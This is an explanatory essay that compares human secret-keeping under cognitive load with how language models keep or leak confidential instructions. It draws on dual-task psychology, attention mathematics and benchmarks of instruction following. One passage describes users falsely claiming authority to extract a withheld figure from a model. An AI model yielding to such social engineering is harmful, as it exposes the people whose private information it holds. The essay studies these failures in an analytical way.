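# What human secret-keeping under cognitive load suggests about machine confidentiality

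## What are a secret, a leak and cognitive load?

Keeping a secret means withholding information from a particular audience when one could supply it. This takes some effort, and people commonly believe that they do it worse when their minds are busy with something else. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, now handle private information during long tasks, so the same worry applies to them. Whether people and models would fail for the same reasons is a separate, harder question.

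Suppose an employee in a finance department knows that the company will lay off a tenth of its staff in March. The quarterly report is due at five, and while the employee works on it, a colleague keeps asking whether the office will get new desks and whether the team should book its summer trip. Now suppose an assistant model writes the report instead. The model's instructions include the layoff figure, because the budget makes no sense without it, along with an order not to mention it to staff. The same colleague asks the model the same questions while it drafts the report.

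In both cases the layoff is a secret, meaning information that its holder intends, or has been instructed, to keep from a particular audience. The definition specifies an audience because a secret can be known to some people, as the layoff is to the board. It includes instructions because we can check what a model was instructed to withhold without settling whether the model intends anything.

### How a secret gets out

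A disclosure explicitly states the secret, or enough to identify it. The employee might answer the question about desks with "we won't need them after the layoffs". "We'll be a tenth smaller by April" would also be a disclosure. A slip is a disclosure that the holder did not mean to make. The model might slip by mentioning savings "following the March redundancies" in a paragraph of the draft that staff will read.

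A secret can also get out when nobody states it. An employee who turns vague about every date after March leaves a trace, which is a feature of what someone says that lets an observer infer the secret. A model also leaves a trace if it talks freely about desks and parking but says it cannot discuss headcount. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (Holtzman and West, 2026) gives the example of a financial assistant told not to mention that its company is short of capital. When it writes a report on an unrelated subject, phrases such as "running out of money" appear in the text.

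Searching a text for the secret word will find many slips, but it will miss a trace like that one. Detecting a trace takes an observer, usually in a forced-choice test, where the observer sees two texts and picks the one whose author had a given secret in mind. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Holtzman and West had models write stories while keeping a word such as "violin" or "copper" secret. The word never appeared in any story, yet a second model matched word to story up to 79% of the time.

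The employee can also be tricked into leaking. Someone rings, claims to be from the payroll contractor and asks how many leavers to expect in March, and the employee gives the number. Security people call this social engineering, which means getting information or access by deceiving or persuading the person who holds it. Unlike in a slip, the employee meant to give the answer but was mistaken about who was asking, or why. A model can make the same mistake when a user's message falsely claims an authority that would entitle the user to the figure.

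A leak is different from a decision to tell. If the employee warns a friend who is about to sign a mortgage, the employee has decided that something else matters more than the secret, and the ability to keep secrets hasn't failed. This distinction is harder to draw in models, because developers also train them to be honest and to avoid harm, and a model may state the layoff figure because those considerations outweighed the instruction to keep it secret. If the model writes out its reasoning first, an experimenter can look there for an argument for telling, though the absence of one proves little. An experimenter can better avoid the problem by choosing a secret that nobody has any reason to reveal, such as "copper", though this makes the test less realistic because nothing is at stake in keeping it.

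### What it means to be busy

Working memory is the small store that keeps information active while a person uses it. For example, it holds the first half of a sum while the person works on the second. Psychologists once put its size at about seven items, but *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, a 2025 review, gives the later estimate as four, plus or minus one. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) puts the limit at about three or four items or "chunks". A chunk is several items that a person has learned to treat as one, as people who know the company IBM do with the letters I, B and M.

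The layoff is stored in the employee's long-term memory, along with their address and the rules of chess, so it does not take up one of those places all afternoon. Noticing that a reply is about to touch on the layoff, and finding another reply in time, presumably requires some of that space.

Cognitive load is the demand that a second task, time pressure or material held in mind places on limited mental capacity. Theories differ on why one task interferes with another. The simplest way to produce load in a laboratory is to give people a number to remember. In the third study of *Separate and unequal*, a 2026 paper on moral judgement, participants had 15 seconds to memorise either two digits or eight. They then read about something a stranger had done, rated the stranger's character, and typed the number back. Two digits leave most of working memory free, but eight exceed it unless the person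 groups or rehearses them, which takes effort for as long as they have to remember the number.

Researchers can also impose cognitive load with visual patterns instead of digits. In *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, Isler and Yilmaz (2022) showed people dots in a grid before each of five reasoning problems and asked them afterwards to pick the grid they had seen from four options. The experiment ran online, where participants could photograph the screen, so the grid stayed visible only while they held down two keys at opposite ends of the keyboard.

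Other methods keep the second task running the whole time. For example, people may repeat syllables aloud while they do something else, and the experimenter can make the repetition more demanding. *Variability and methodological choices in articulatory suppression tasks*, a 2026 review, ranks "ba-be-bi-bo-bu" as a heavier load than "the", and two repetitions a second as heavier than one. Experimenters can also use a deadline instead of a second task. Isler and Yilmaz gave some participants ten seconds per problem and others five.

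Did any of it work? Asking is the obvious check. In *Separate and unequal*, people with eight digits rated the difficulty of keeping the number in mind at 5.54 on a seven-point scale, against 3.69 for people with two. *Eye tracking study to analyze context encoding during phishing decision making* (2026) used a standard workload questionnaire, the NASA-TLX, to confirm that solving puzzles had burdened students who were sorting emails. But people have poor insight into their own thinking and may report the strain they suppose the experimenter wants, as Isler and Yilmaz point out, so a check on performance is better. One version appears in *Cognitive neuropsychological and neuroanatomic predictors of naturalistic action performance*, a 2025 study of stroke patients. The researchers first found the longest string of digits each patient could repeat. The patients then pressed a key whenever a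 dot appeared, first with nothing else to do and later while repeating strings one digit shorter than their own maximum. The cost of the load is a subtraction:

dual-task cost = average reaction time with the digits − average reaction time without them

This has the further merit of fitting the load to the person, since six digits may crush one participant and hardly trouble another.

Isler and Yilmaz gave people five reasoning problems in which a wrong answer comes to mind first. In one, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1.00 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 pence, not 10. People under no pressure solved 2.24 of the five on average. Dot grids lowered that to about 1.9, and deadlines lowered it to roughly 1.6 at ten seconds and 1.5 at five. The deadlines had the larger effect even though only about 63% of answers met the ten-second limit and 30% met the five-second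 one. They also produced more ordinary careless errors, which suggests that time pressure does more than prevent reflection. The effect of the grids was small, and when Isler and Yilmaz compared it against each of the two control groups separately, it was significant against only one.

Load can also make a task harder without changing the behaviour being studied. The participants in *Separate and unequal* found eight digits much harder than two, but their judgements of character came out the same. An experiment on secrets therefore has to show both that the load was real and that the rate of leaks changed with it. The evidence on trickery is also incomplete. In *Phishing detection in multitasking contexts* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), people became worse at recognising fraudulent emails when their working memory was loaded. Failing to recognise a fraud is a step towards handing over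 a password, but it is not the same act.

### Where a secret sits in a language model

Current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of one; "layoffs" might become "lay" and "offs". Software first cuts the text into tokens and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The context window is all the text the model can read when it produces its next token. For the assistant in the example, this includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the colleague's questions, the spreadsheets for the report and whatever the model has written so far. Context windows can now hold hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, and the text in them stays there word for word.

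The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer does two things. In the attention step, each position in the text draws weighted information from earlier positions. The network computes three vectors for every position: a query (roughly, what would be useful here), a key (what this position has on offer) and a value (the content itself). The weight that position i gives to position j depends on how well the query at i matches the key at j:

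weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) ÷ the sum of exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d) over every position m up to and including i

Here d is the number of entries in each query and key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a workable range. The position then receives the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. The weights at one position add up to one, which may resemble a fixed budget, but this doesn't settle whether a transformer has anything like limited attention in the human sense. Each layer does this several times in parallel with different queries and keys. A smaller network then processes each position separately.

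The model converts the final vector at the top of the stack into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. Software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process. Because sampling is random, the same prompt can produce a discreet answer on one run and a slip on the next, so experiments measure how often slips occur.

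Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning consists of ordinary tokens in the same window, and it lets the model record intermediate results, much as a person does on scrap paper. Developers often hide it from the user. A secret that appears in the reasoning is disclosed only if the user can see that reasoning.

The layoff figure and the confidentiality instruction telling the model not to reveal it are each a handful of tokens near the top of the context window. Training makes a model likely to follow such an instruction, but the basic design does not keep the secret separate. The secret, the instruction and the spreadsheet all go through the same layers, and any later position can draw on any of them. Holtzman and West put the secret word sometimes in the system prompt and sometimes in the user's message. They also varied the instruction. One version told the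 model not to mention the word or hint at it, while a stronger one told it to avoid any associated themes or imagery. An operator can add a filter outside the model that blocks forbidden words, which would catch many slips but miss traces that don't contain those words.

A model can also hold secrets in its weights, the numbers fixed during training, which are more like a person's long-term memory. In daily use, most private material arrives through the context window. OpenAI's Dots, for example, are assistants within ChatGPT that browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user opens to them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). One use described in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* is to find that a television the user bought a few weeks ago has dropped in price, check the shop's policy and, once the user approves,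 start a refund request. Dots will soon have their own email addresses, so that users can copy them in on messages (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Halfway through a long job, such an assistant could have a bank statement, a doctor's letter and an email from a stranger in its window together.

### When a likeness counts

If the employee and the model both reveal the layoff on the same busy afternoon, that is only weak evidence that they work alike, because very different systems can fail in similar ways. For the analogy to be useful, the same change in conditions must move the outcome in the same direction for both, and for a comparable reason. The reasons are comparable if the part that fails does the same job in each, even if the parts are physically different.

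Suppose an employee discloses a secret more often when remembering eight digits instead of two, and a model discloses one more often when writing a longer and harder report. The employee may have had too little capacity left to check each reply before speaking. The longer report, however, also put more text between the model's instruction and the sentence it was writing, and it contained more sentences, each of which could disclose the secret. If each sentence has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of disclosing it, a report of 20 sentences does so about 2% of the time and a report of 400 about 33%, even though the model guards the secret equally well in each sentence. The same arithmetic applies to a person who talks for longer.

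Counting disclosures per sentence removes that difference. Padding the context window with text that demands no work helps with the other. If padding raises the disclosure rate as much as real work does, distance or length is the more likely cause. The closest human case would then be someone who forgot a morning instruction by the afternoon, whether or not they were busy.

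## Why do two tasks interfere with each other in people?

People who do two things at once usually do at least one of them more slowly or less well. Psychologists call this dual-task interference, and they still disagree about its cause. Some think the mind has a bottleneck, a processing stage that can handle only one task at a time. Others think tasks run side by side but draw on a limited supply of capacity, or on several separate supplies. Another explanation is crosstalk, which is interference that arises because two tasks use the same internal representations. The theories differ on which kinds of work would make the employee more likely to reveal the layoffs while finishing a report.

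### One decision at a time

Most of the evidence comes from a simple experiment in which a person hears a tone and presses one of two keys according to its pitch. Shortly afterwards a letter appears, and the person names it aloud. The closer together the two signals come, the longer the person takes to name the letter. Telford reported a delay of this kind in 1931 and called it the psychological refractory period, after the brief interval in which a neuron that has just fired will not normally fire again.

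*Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (Pashler, 1994) reviews experiments in which the delay persisted even when people answered one signal by voice and the other with a foot, or heard one signal and saw the other, so it doesn't come from two fingers getting in each other's way. The delay nearly disappears when people may ignore the first signal, so the work of responding to that signal must cause it.

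In 1952 Welford proposed a bottleneck. Divide each task into perception (A), decision (B) and response (C), and suppose that any of these can overlap with the other task except that only one decision can happen at a time. If SOA is the delay between the two signals, the second response takes

RT₂ = max(A₁ + B₁, SOA + A₂) + B₂ + C₂ − SOA

The second decision can start only once the person has made the first one, at A₁ + B₁, and perceived the second signal, at SOA + A₂, so it starts at the later of those two times. The formula subtracts SOA at the end because the second response time is measured from the second signal.

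Suppose that in both tasks perception takes 100 milliseconds (ms), the decision 200 ms and the response 100 ms. If the second signal comes 50 ms after the first, the person has perceived it by 150 ms but is busy with the first decision until 300 ms, so RT₂ = 300 + 200 + 100 − 50 = 550 ms. If it comes 500 ms after the first, the first task is already finished and the second decision can start as soon as the signal is perceived at 600 ms, so RT₂ = 600 + 200 + 100 − 500 = 400 ms. The first response takes 400 ms in both cases.

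Pashler compares this to a bank with one teller. A customer who dawdles at the window holds up the next in line, but one who counts the money after leaving the window does not. The next customer can also fill in a deposit slip slowly without losing time, because they would have been waiting anyway. In the formula, adding 50 ms to A₂ doesn't change the second task's response time at the short delay, but adds the full 50 ms at the long one.

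In experiments, dimming the second signal slowed people less when the two signals came close together. Making the second decision harder by scrambling which key went with which shape added about 60 ms, whatever the delay between the signals. When people had to press three keys instead of one in the first task, they took 489 ms longer to finish it, but their second response came only 64 ms later.

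Recalling a memorised word and rotating an image in the mind also have to wait, so they seem to need the same bottleneck as choosing a response. In some informal studies by Whipple and Pashler, silently subtracting sevens badly disrupted tasks that required a choice. But a person can mostly still recognise a familiar letter while deciding about something else.

### Sharing the work

Kahneman suggested in 1973 that people divide a limited supply of mental capacity between tasks. In Tombu and Jolicoeur's 2003 version, the decisions for the two tasks run in parallel, each more slowly than it would alone.

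With the same numbers and a delay of 50 ms, the first decision has full capacity from 100 ms until the second begins at 150 ms. If each then gets half, the first finishes at 450 ms instead of 300 ms. The second then gets full capacity and finishes at 500 ms. The second response takes 550 ms, as it did with a bottleneck, but the first now takes 550 ms instead of 400 ms. Experimenters therefore have to look at the first response to tell the theories apart.

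It is hard to test whether people can share capacity between two tasks, because most experimenters tell them to answer the first signal as fast as they can. That instruction gives people good reason not to share capacity, even if they can. Pashler removed this priority and asked for equal effort on both tasks. Some people produced the two responses together as a pair, and most answered one task and then the other. *Dual-task interference with equal task emphasis* (Ruthruff, Pashler and Hazeltine, 2003) reported much the same in two further experiments. People apparently did not share capacity even when they had a reason to, though this doesn't show that they can't.

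Other results suggest that people can choose how much to overlap two tasks. In *On the Optimality of Serial and Parallel Processing*, Miller, Ulrich and Rolke (2009) varied how often the second signal came soon after the first. The more often it did, the more people seemed to shift from taking the tasks in turn to working on them in parallel. If a built-in limit forced people to take the tasks in turn, how often the signals came close together should not matter.

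Everyday tasks may also differ from pairs of key presses. In *Fast cars, slow words?* (Hansen, Fuhrmeister and colleagues, 2026), people talked freely about subjects such as a typical Sunday while they drove in a simulator. On an empty road they spoke about as fluently as they did without driving. When these German drivers had to keep to the left and face oncoming traffic, they paused more, and their average run of speech between pauses fell from 5.78 morphemes (words or meaningful parts of words) to 5.46. Talking and driving tended to get worse in the same five-second windows, whereas one should improve while the other suffers if they take turns at a bottleneck. Hansen and colleagues attribute this to shared capacity running out. The evidence is thin, because they analysed only 20 people, and the link with speech was statistically clear for variation in driving speed (p = 0.011) but not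 for variation in lane position (p = 0.214).

Brain recordings have not settled the question either. In *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference*, den Otter, Dame and colleagues (2026) reanalysed scalp recordings from 24 people to estimate when perception, decision and response began on each trial. When the signals for the two tasks came 300 ms apart, people finished the first task before starting the second on some trials but not others. The first response was slower but more accurate when the tasks overlapped. They conclude that no fixed processing architecture exists.

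That claim seems too strong. People can perceive the second signal during the first task even with a bottleneck, which accounts for some of the overlap. A slow first response also gives the second task more time to start, so the slowness may have caused the overlap rather than resulted from it. The average first response time was nearly the same at the short delay (567 ms) and the long one (571 ms), as expected with a bottleneck.

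### When the tasks resemble each other

Wickens and others argued that people have several supplies of capacity, such as one for verbal material and another for spatial material, and that two tasks interfere only to the extent that they draw on the same supply. In an experiment Shaffer reported in 1975, people learned fairly easily to repeat speech aloud while copy-typing, but found it much harder to read aloud while taking dictation. Both pairs of tasks involve listening, reading, speaking and typing, but in the harder pair one task turns print into speech and the other turns speech into print.

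Separate mental resources cannot fully explain interference, because very different tasks still interfere with each other. *Visual-manual response selection produces dual-task interference in auditory-verbal memory encoding* (2026) combined memorizing spoken material with responding by hand to a display. Performance on both tasks suffered, which is consistent with their sharing a general capacity.

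Crosstalk theories attribute interference to the content of the tasks. Navon and Miller had people search one pair of words for a boy's name and another pair for a city. People were slower at the name search when the other pair contained a boy's name.

In a subtler case, people see a coloured letter and press a left or right key for its colour, then a left or right foot pedal for its identity. *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks*, a 2026 review, reports that they press the key faster when the pedal they are about to press is on the same side, so the second response must already be influencing the first. Psychologists call this backward crosstalk and have reproduced it many times. *Efficient multitasking*, a 2015 review, counts it as evidence that people can work on the second decision during the supposed bottleneck. Defenders of the bottleneck reply that a response can become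 active early even though people still settle on only one at a time.

Musslick, Cohen and their colleagues argue that the brain uses the same representations for different tasks, despite the interference this causes, because sharing them makes learning faster. *Multitasking Capability Versus Learning Efficiency in Neural Network Architectures* (Musslick, Saxe and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this trade-off in simulations of small neural networks.

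A network that can respond to an object's colour, shape or texture by naming it, pressing a key or pointing has nine possible tasks. It could use one set of units for each feature, whatever the response, or a separate set for each task. With shared units, practice at naming colours also helps the network press keys for colours. But if it has to name the colour and press a key for the shape at the same time, each task activates wrong responses in the other, because the colour units also connect to the keys and the shape units to the voice. The network can avoid this crosstalk only by doing the tasks in turn. On this view, the apparent bottleneck in people arises because they queue their decisions to prevent crosstalk.

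Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, calculated when this bargain is worthwhile. An agent earns one point for each task it gets right, but with shared representations it must do the tasks in sequence and loses C points for each place that a task waits in the queue. Let n be the number of tasks that arrive together, E[ ] an average over occasions, and S the total successes expected per task over the whole period. Sharing pays as long as C is below

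C* = 2 × E[n] × (1 − S(separate) ÷ S(shared)) ÷ E[n(n − 1)]

In their simulations, one task arrived 70% of the time, and two, three and four tasks each arrived 10% of the time. E[n] is then 1.6 and E[n(n − 1)] is 2. If separate representations yield three-quarters as many successes as shared ones because they take longer to learn, C* is 0.4, so sharing scores higher unless the penalty for each place in the queue exceeds 0.4 points. Across a wide range of settings, the simulated agent chose faster learning and gave up the ability to multitask later. The simulations assumed the learning curves, though, so they show that this trade can be sensible, but not that human brains make it.

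Even modest overlap between tasks sharply limits how many a network can do at once, and making the network larger helps little. In *Topological limits to the parallel processing capability of network architectures*, Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2021) treat this as a general tension between learning flexibly and doing tasks in parallel. *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) reports the same trade-off in deeper networks that learn more complex tasks.

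Similarity between tasks often matters less than crosstalk theories predict. Pashler and O'Brien found about the same delay with two identical tasks as with two different ones. The different tasks may still share some hidden representation, such as the one for left and right, but unless a crosstalk theory specifies in advance what two tasks share, it can explain any result.

### What practice changes

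Practice shrinks the psychological refractory period but generally does not remove it. The period can shrink even if people still make only one decision at a time. In the earlier example, suppose practice cuts each decision from 200 ms to 100 ms. The second response then takes 350 ms at the short delay and 300 ms at the long one, so the slowdown falls from 150 ms to 50 ms.

The network simulations suggest that the kind of practice matters too. In *Navigating the Trade-Off*, whether a network shared representations between tasks depended on whether it trained on them one at a time or together. If people are similar, an employee who has rehearsed discreet answers in a quiet room may still struggle to give them when busy, and would do better to rehearse them while working.

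### What each theory predicts for a secret

Suppose the colleague asks about new desks while the employee is working out a figure for the report. The employee has to understand the question, choose a reply that doesn't reveal the layoffs, and say it. Checking the reply is presumably part of the decision stage, since it involves recalling what must stay secret and perhaps rewording the reply.

If checking has to pass through the bottleneck, any second task that requires decisions or recall will delay it, whatever the task is about. With the numbers above, an employee who waits for the check would reply in 550 ms instead of 400, but the delay alone wouldn't cause a leak. A leak becomes a risk if the employee starts talking at 450 ms because a longer pause would look odd. A bottleneck therefore makes leaks likely mainly when the holder is both busy and in a hurry to answer.

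Remembering digits, the standard laboratory load, may not occupy the bottleneck. Pashler notes that remembering a modest string of digits slows another task only slightly. Making that task's signal harder to see still slows people by the usual amount. If the digits were delaying decisions, people could make out the signal while they waited, and the harder signal would not slow them further. He thinks the digits instead leave people less prepared for the other task. An employee remembering a number might then be less ready to guard the secret, even when no other decision is delaying the response.

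| Theory | Second task that should cause the most leaks | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | One with frequent decisions or recall, on any subject | Leaks cluster when the employee must decide something for the report and answer promptly |
| Capacity sharing | The most demanding one, on any subject | The report may suffer too, while easy work costs little |
| Multiple resources | One that uses words, as the reply does | An equally hard visual task does less harm |
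| Crosstalk | One that resembles the secret, such as a staffing budget | Equally hard work on an unrelated subject does little harm |

The evidence favours a limited central capacity that people usually give to one decision at a time but can sometimes split between two. Crosstalk adds to the interference when the tasks share content. There is strong evidence that similar content doesn't explain all interference, because tasks with almost nothing in common also interfere reliably. The evidence against a strict bottleneck is weaker, partly because the bottleneck's defenders can explain some of it. The people in these studies were pressing keys, naming things or chatting, and had nothing to hide. If the findings carry over to secrets, any demanding work should make the employee's check slower or less reliable, and work on the staffing budget should have the largest effect.

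## Does a transformer have anything like limited attention?

A transformer has no single supply of attention that one task can use up at another's expense. Language models still do worse when they have a long text in the context window, many instructions to follow, many similar items to keep apart, a hard task alongside an easy one, or too little room to write out their reasoning. These situations resemble being busy, and any of them could count as load, but they don't all affect the same part of the network.

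### A fixed number of steps for each token

When the assistant in the example writes its report, it runs every layer once for each token, whether the next word is "the" or the total of a long column of figures, so it can't spend longer on the harder one. Each layer also processes all the positions in the prompt together, so the model processes the colleague's question about desks at the same time as the budget.

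A longer text requires more arithmetic, because attention has to compare each position with more earlier ones, but the hardware can make those comparisons side by side. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated how many operations have to happen one after another before a model produces a token. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, the number is at most

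11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. This gives 11,522 steps for a text of 1,024 tokens and 11,662 for one of 131,072, so a text 128 times as long adds only about 1% to the chain.

If a problem needs more consecutive steps than one pass allows, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back. Each new token starts another pass through the layers, and in a standard transformer, writing a token is the only way for a result from the last layers to reach the first ones again. Some experimental designs feed hidden vectors back into the network instead of tokens, so they can calculate for longer without writing anything.

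Nothing in a transformer's structure makes one task wait for another, so it has no direct counterpart to the psychological refractory period. If two prompts are the same length, a model takes roughly as long to produce a token whether the prompt contains one task or two. Any difficulty the second task adds has to show up as more errors or more written reasoning.

Two features of a transformer could act partly as a bottleneck. The model writes one token at a time, so it must answer one question before the other, although the text of the second question stays intact while it answers the first. It also processes both tasks in the same vectors, where information about them may mix.

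### A longer text

The attention weights look most like a limited supply, because those at one position add up to one. The softmax is the formula that ensures this, and a head is one of the parallel copies of the attention step in each layer. Suppose that the confidentiality instruction takes up 20 tokens, and that one head gives each of them a score s points higher than it gives each of n other tokens. The instruction then receives this share of the weight:

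share = 20 × eˢ ÷ (20 × eˢ + n)

With an advantage of 5 points, the instruction's total weight is 20 × e⁵, or about 2,968. Against 1,000 other tokens, its share of the attention is 2,968 ÷ 3,968, or about 75%. Against 100,000, its share is 2,968 ÷ 102,968, or about 3%. The extra tokens could be blank filler, so the dilution comes from the length of the text, not the difficulty of the work.

*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores stay within fixed limits, the weight on every item shrinks towards zero as the number of items grows. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that to keep its share, an item needs a score advantage that rises with the logarithm of the length. A logarithm grows slowly, so the extra advantage needed is modest. In the example, raising the advantage from 5 points to 9.6 brings the instruction back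 to 75% against 100,000 tokens.

Training can produce sharper attention scores like that, especially when it includes long texts. A large model also has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, and a few that attend sharply to instructions may be enough. Positions in the middle of the text can take in information from the instruction and pass it to later positions, so the model doesn't depend on one head attending across the whole context window.

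Engineers can change the formula too. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) studies versions of the softmax that adjust for length, and another method that keeps only a shortlist of documents. *DashAttention* (2026) points out that keeping only the highest-scoring tokens limits how far the weight can spread. If the head in the example kept only the top 100 tokens, the instruction would get about 97% of the weight however long the text was.

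Dilution also can't explain all of the harm from longer prompts. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put the facts needed for a problem at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and filler in between. With 30,000 tokens in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the facts word for word for 970 of 1,000 exam questions, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. The drop was similar when they blocked attention to the filler. The distance between facts and question must have caused that drop, because the filler could no longer draw attention away from the facts.

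The larger models of that generation varied widely in how much filler hurt them. With 30,000 blank spaces added, GPT-4o still added up variables perfectly, while Claude 3.5's score on exam questions fell by 67.6 percentage points. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

Newer models can usually find one sentence in a million tokens, which is the simplest version of the problem. The software vendor CodingFleet lists scores of 96% for GPT-5.5 and 99% for Gemini 3. Newer models do worse on MRCR v2, a test that hides eight similar items in a long conversation and asks for a particular one. At a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026). GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on texts of between half a million and a million tokens.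 CodingFleet reports that its successor, GPT-5.5, scored 74%, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell to 32.2%. Two consecutive versions from the same developer can differ by more than 40 points, so training probably matters more here than any limit built into transformers.

Models also do worse in long conversations. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared 15 models when they received a task all at once and when a simulated user revealed it over several messages. On average, they performed 39% worse in the conversations. Their best attempts were only somewhat worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts grew a lot. They tended to guess at a solution early and then rely on that guess, so the decline looks more like sticking with a mistake than like overload.

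### More instructions at once

In a test called IFScale, a model writes a business report that must include between 10 and 500 specified words. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that the best of 20 models included only 68% of the words when given 500. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily. Most of the errors were omissions.

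Another test in the same review gave five models between 10 and 160 rules. By 80 rules, almost every answer broke at least one. This doesn't by itself show that the rules interfere with each other, because a model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all 80 in fewer than 2% of its answers. The falling share of required words in IFScale is better evidence of interference, although a report with 500 required words is also harder to write.

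Kutomanov removed that difficulty by pairing a text of random words with rules that each replace one word with another. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 rules while getting 95% of the replacements right. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19. A second paper, *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026), measured seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and Nemotron 3 Ultra, and found capacities of 10 to 36 rules. It defines capacity differently, so the two papers' numbers aren't directly comparable.

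The second paper also separates errors by type. A model may lose its place in the text, apply a rule wrongly, or change a word that no rule covers, which Kutomanov calls a misfire. In GPT-4o mini's answers that kept their line structure, misfires outnumbered failed replacements. In 95% of misfires, the inserted word came from one of the rules. Two-thirds of the answers with misfires had also applied every rule correctly wherever it belonged. Applying rules in the wrong places is closer to crosstalk than to a simple shortage of capacity, which one would expect to make the model drop rules.

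Models also follow requirements less accurately as a conversation gets longer, especially when there are several. In a test called SEQUOR, which Kutomanov also describes, models had to follow style or format requirements through a 50-turn conversation. Accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first and last turns with one requirement, and by more than 38% with several.

### A second task

The closest equivalent of a human dual-task experiment is to give a model a second task while it follows an instruction. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) used instructions that a program can check, such as writing an essay in capital letters. o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B followed 86% to 89% of these instructions when they had no other task, and 67% to 72% when the prompt also included five school arithmetic problems.

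Compliance tended to fall most for instructions about the end of the answer, such as a required closing phrase. It did not fall for bans on particular words when there was one arithmetic problem. Mittal suggests this is because a ban applies at every token, while a closing phrase is needed only after hundreds of tokens of other work. Each type of instruction had only six prompts, so this pattern needs confirming.

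Stating the instruction prominently and repeating a reminder at the end of the prompt raised compliance to between 90% and 100%. But those prompts also left out the essay, so the models had less to write. With one arithmetic problem, the average reply was 317 tokens instead of 624.

The evidence that the format instruction harmed the arithmetic is weaker still. The accuracy of o4-mini fell from 93% on one problem without a format instruction to 27% on three problems with the instruction, so the number of problems changed too. With five problems its accuracy was 54%, twice as high as with three, which load alone wouldn't produce. *REST* (2025) is better controlled. It puts several questions in one prompt and rotates them so that each appears in every position, although adding questions still lengthens the prompt and the answer.

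*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (Gupta, Liu and Zou, 2026) describes an experiment similar to those in which psychologists ask people to remember digits. Five small open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families had to remember three words in order while they solved problems. Their accuracy in mathematics was 88.3% without the words and 88.5% with them. Counting keywords instead lowered it to 82.2%. On analogies, where the models scored only 45% without the words, remembering them lowered accuracy by 6.5 points. The words stay in the context window while the model works, so it isn't surprising that remembering them often doesn't reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell much further, from 89.5% to 55.1%, when Gupta and colleagues shuffled the statements of several mathematics problems together, even without a second task.

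*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) contains the best-controlled test of how a second task affects recent models. Dai and Fan gave models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas, and found the length beyond which each model usually miscounted. The median across 205 models was 50 items and the maximum was 627. They then placed another task before the row, or a passage of the same length that required almost no work.

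The easy passages left the limit at between 90% and 103% of its usual value. Following a chain of pointers, in which each entry names the next, cut it to 67% in Claude Sonnet 5, and the drop appeared in all five repetitions. Applying a recolouring rule to a grid cut it to 81% in Gemini 3.7 Flash, but the easy passage had already cut it to 91%, and there was no clear difference between the two. Neither model showed a clear drop under the other tasks. A general shortage of capacity should have produced a more consistent effect. However, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes kept its count but got the grid wrong, so it may have sacrificed accuracy on one task to maintain the other.

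The loss is clearer on longer jobs. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) evaluated seven coding agents (models that edit and test software on their own) on 200 programming tasks. The agents worked on the tasks once without interruption and once interleaved with four other unfinished tasks. Claude Opus 5 completed 53.5% without interruption and 41.5% with interleaving. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 52.5% to 38%. The average loss across all seven agents was 11.5 percentage points.

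They then added a program that selected the history relevant to the current task and kept short notes on its progress. Without the program, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had completed 46.5% of the tasks when uninterrupted and 31.5% when switching between them. With it, those rates were 46% and 47%. The agent still had all five tasks to work on, so the workload hadn't used up some limited capacity. The lower score when switching seems to have come from the jumbled record in the context window.

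### Similar items that compete

Psychologists call it proactive interference when something a person learned earlier makes it harder to recall something newer, as when an old phone number comes to mind instead of the current one. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested this in models by giving them a stream of updates to named values and asking for the latest. As the number of updates grew, accuracy fell, and the wrong answers were usually older values of the same item. The length of the text was not the cause. In a summary of this work, Kutomanov notes that Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it tracked two items and right less than 5% of the time when it tracked 46 in a text of the same length.

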